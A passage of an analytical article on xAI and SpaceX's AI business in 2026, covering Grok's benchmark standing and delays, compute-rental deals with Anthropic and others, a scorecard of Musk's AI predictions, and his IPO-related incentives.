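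Grok 4.6 was also cheaper than Anthropic's Opus 5. SpaceX charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $5 and $25. Grok saved customers more money on long office assignments because it needed about 53 steps per task, compared with about 103 for Opus 5.

Both compute and data seem to have contributed to the improvement. Grok 4.5, the model before Grok 4.6, has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as the version that was answering most questions on X. Musk said xAI had also trained Grok 4.5 on data from Cursor, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). For Grok 4.6, the company extended that extra training and used Grok 4.5 to rewrite many of the new model's training examples, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026).

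SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, about twice investors' valuation of the company in November 2025. The deal gave SpaceX a product that programmers already used and a record of how they work, which is useful for training a coding model.

Not everyone accepted that Grok had caught up. Axios quoted John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, as saying, "I wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic." Both companies had stronger models they hadn't released, so comparing public models made xAI look closer than it was.

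### How Grok fell behind again

In the week Grok 4.6 was released, Musk said Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models". Later that month he sounded less confident, admitting to Cursor's staff that Grok was behind and saying, "I'm not used to losing." McIntyre (2026) also quotes these remarks in *Musk Loses The AI Race*, and notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all among the 25 most downloaded apps in Apple's App Store, while Grok was not.

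Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September, almost two weeks after the end of Musk's predicted range (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). When Artificial Analysis introduced its new index in late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50 points. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, so any Grok model was at least eight points behind. August's scores came from an older version of the index, but Grok had still fallen from two points behind the leader to at least eight in less than three months, mostly because its rivals had released better models.

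Grok 4.8, the next version, was also late. On 10 November Musk said it had only just begun reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported that he blamed part of the delay on the company's decision to rewrite its training and inference software in C and C++. He also said the model's current state didn't impress him. According to IBTimes UK, he called it "not as good" as Opus 5.5 and predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

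Grok 4.8 may have improved since then, because reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores considerably. But by 18 November newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had overtaken Opus 5.5 and held the top three places, so Grok began December behind at least three companies. It is very unlikely to catch up by the end of the year, although Musk's promise looked quite reasonable in August.

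### Renting chips to rivals

SpaceX has been much more successful at selling compute to the AI companies that are ahead of it. Anthropic, by far its largest tenant, agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By late September the maximum had risen to $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). A month later the maximum was $120.5 billion.

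| Tenant | Monthly payment | Runs until | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $3.1 billion once all the capacity is ready, expected in December 2026 | 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Google | $920 million from October 2026 | June 2029 | About $30 billion |
| Reflection AI, an American start-up | $150 million | End of 2029 | Up to $6.3 billion |

The Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings. Google's terms come from *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (The Straits Times, 2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Reflection's terms come from *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026).

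At full rates the three contracts bring in about $4.2 billion a month, or $50 billion a year. SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025, from rockets, Starlink, X and AI, was $18.7 billion.

Renting out chips also looks profitable if the customers stay. In June, Anthropic was paying $15 billion a year for about 325,000 chips, which need at most a gigawatt by Musk's ratio. Forethought estimates that a gigawatt of computing on the ground would cost $25.6 billion for the hardware and $37.6 billion for everything over five years. Anthropic's payments would therefore cover the hardware in under two years and the full five-year cost in about two and a half.

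But either side can end the deal early by giving 90 days' notice after January 2027 under one agreement and after March 2027 under the other, so Anthropic could be gone by the end of May. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term, which lets it take the chips back for Grok. SpaceX told the securities regulator that it could easily find other customers because compute is so scarce. That is probably true today, but customers are most likely to leave when compute stops being scarce, and then SpaceX would struggle to replace them at the same price.

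One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic depends less on SpaceX than SpaceX does on it. Anthropic plans to spend at least $518 billion on computing over ten years, and as of September about a sixth of that was to go to SpaceX.

SpaceX may have rented out Colossus 1, its first large data centre in Memphis, partly because of technical problems. Bloomberg reported that the company had trouble connecting it to its other sites. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, summarises the problems as slow connections and mismatched chips. xAI couldn't easily add the site to a large training run, which helps explain why it trailed in March despite having spare compute. A tenant could still use the site for other jobs.

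Whether renting out chips makes SpaceX a winner depends on the measure. SpaceX could become one of the largest AI businesses by revenue without a leading model. But renting works against the quality of its own models, because Grok can't use the chips that Anthropic is using. By Musk's own standard, success at renting out chips doesn't make SpaceX a winner. When the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis suggested in May that he aim for the best hardware instead of the best model, Musk answered that he would never stop trying to make xAI the best, IBTimes UK reported.

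SpaceX could still win on compute. On its August earnings call, Musk gave a "tentative target" of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling on the ground by the end of 2027, or close to 15 with delays, as reported by Sataua (2026) in *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors*. If SpaceX ends 2026 with two gigawatts, it would have to add 1.5 gigawatts a month for a year to reach 20, and each month's addition would be more than it owned in total in August. At 20 gigawatts, it would have nearly as much as Patel thought the whole world had for AI in February.

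This target fits badly with Musk's argument for going to orbit. If SpaceX can find power for another 18 gigawatts on land in one year, electricity on Earth isn't yet the barrier he describes. If it can't, he has badly overestimated how fast his company will grow.

### How Musk's AI predictions have turned out

In March 2024 Musk wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. At the end of 2025, AI could beat almost everyone at competition mathematics but still failed at many jobs an ordinary office worker can do. In July 2026 he estimated that AI would surpass all humans combined within five years, or by 2031, which is up to two years later than his 2024 forecast.

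He did much better with the Memphis data centre. In May 2024 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that he had told investors he wanted a computer with 100,000 Nvidia chips running by the autumn of 2025. xAI switched it on in September 2024, a year early, and said it had taken 122 days to build. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said others would normally need about four years to plan and install such a machine.

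| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI smarter than any single human (March 2024) | End of 2025 | Wrong by most definitions |
| 100,000 chips running in one computer (May 2024) | Autumn 2025 | Right, a year early |
| Grok 3 released (July 2024) | End of 2024 | Seven weeks late |
| Grok 5 released (August 2025) | End of 2025 | Still not out in mid-November 2026 |
| xAI catches up (March 2026) | End of 2026 | Close in August, behind again by October |
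| A new model trained from scratch every month (June 2026) | July to December 2026 | Wrong: August's Grok 4.6 built on Grok 4.5 |
| Grok 4.7 better than all current models (August 2026) | Early September 2026 | Almost two weeks late, and no Grok in the top six in October |
| SpaceX passes two gigawatts (August 2026) | End of 2026 | Open |
| Grok 5 passes Opus 5.5 (November 2026) | January or February 2027 | Open |
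| 20 gigawatts on the ground (August 2026) | End of 2027 | Open |
| xAI far ahead of everyone (March 2026) | March 2029 | Open |

Of the six predictions whose deadlines have passed or that have already failed, only the one about Memphis came true on time. These are well-known statements, not a random sample, so the exact proportion doesn't mean much. Musk has also been right about things that aren't in the table. In June he said early tests of Grok 4.5 put it close to Anthropic's Opus models, and the public rankings in July placed it roughly there.

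Grok 3 took about a quarter longer than Musk expected, Grok 4.7 took between 40% and 90% longer, and Grok 5 has already taken more than three times as long. In May, Grok 5 was "currently being trained", according to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), and its original date had long passed. If the three years Musk gave xAI to leave everyone behind stretch by the same proportions, xAI would do so between late 2029 and 2035, if at all.

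Musk's predictions seem most reliable when his companies can buy the parts and mainly need to assemble them quickly, as with the Memphis computer, which used Nvidia's chips in an existing factory building. They are much less reliable when his engineers first have to invent something, as with Grok 5 or Starship, which reached orbit six and a half years after his first target. Starmind needs both kinds of work. His record is a reason to take his plans for ground data centres seriously, though perhaps not at 20 gigawatts, and to expect the satellites to be late.

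### What Musk stood to gain

SpaceX was preparing to go public when Musk wrote the March posts. It set the share price on 11 June and expected trading to begin on Nasdaq the next day, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). It sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion, and gave the banks an option to buy up to 83 million more.

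That price depended heavily on AI. SpaceX wanted a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, more than 90 times its 2025 revenue. Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026) reported that the launch business brought in only about $4.1 billion that year and lost money, and that the company justified its value partly by describing a potential market of $26.5 trillion. Investors had much more reason to pay such a price if they thought SpaceX would beat everyone in AI than if they saw only rockets and satellite internet.

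Investors were also paying for AI's losses. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its prospectus from 3 June, reports that the AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, more than the $4.4 billion that Starlink earned. AI took about three-quarters of the company's capital spending in the first quarter of 2026. Most of Musk's shares carry ten votes each, so he kept 82.4% of the votes, and investors who disagreed with his AI plans couldn't outvote him. Part of his pay depends on SpaceX reaching a market value of $7.5 trillion and settling a million people on Mars.

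In January Musk called orbital data centres a "no-brainer" at Davos and expected them within two to three years, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. By April SpaceX was warning in a draft filing that the data centres "may not achieve commercial viability" (The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026)). American law requires companies to list their risks, and a long list protects them from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that SpaceX expected to fail.

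The specific statements in the June prospectus are more informative. SpaceX wrote that AI satellites "at scale need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling", which agrees with Forethought's calculations. It also warned that the satellites would wear out before the computers inside them, forcing it to throw away working chips. SpaceX overstated its case when it wrote that nobody had ever tried to run AI computing in orbit, since Starcloud had launched its Nvidia chip seven months earlier.

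Musk's stake makes his forecast weaker evidence, because he had a reason to publish it whether or not it was true. Suppose he would have made it with 90% probability if it were true and 80% if it were false. Somebody who thought the chances were even before reading the post should then raise their estimate only to 53%. But the stake doesn't make the forecast false. Whether satellites can run AI cheaply depends on launch prices, weight and failure rates, which don't change because he owns shares.

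Musk's remarks are more convincing when they go against his interests. In November he was running a listed company that had spent tens of billions of dollars on AI, so he had a strong reason to praise Grok 4.8. His admission that it was worse than Anthropic's model is more useful to investors than his promise that xAI would need a telescope to see its rivals.
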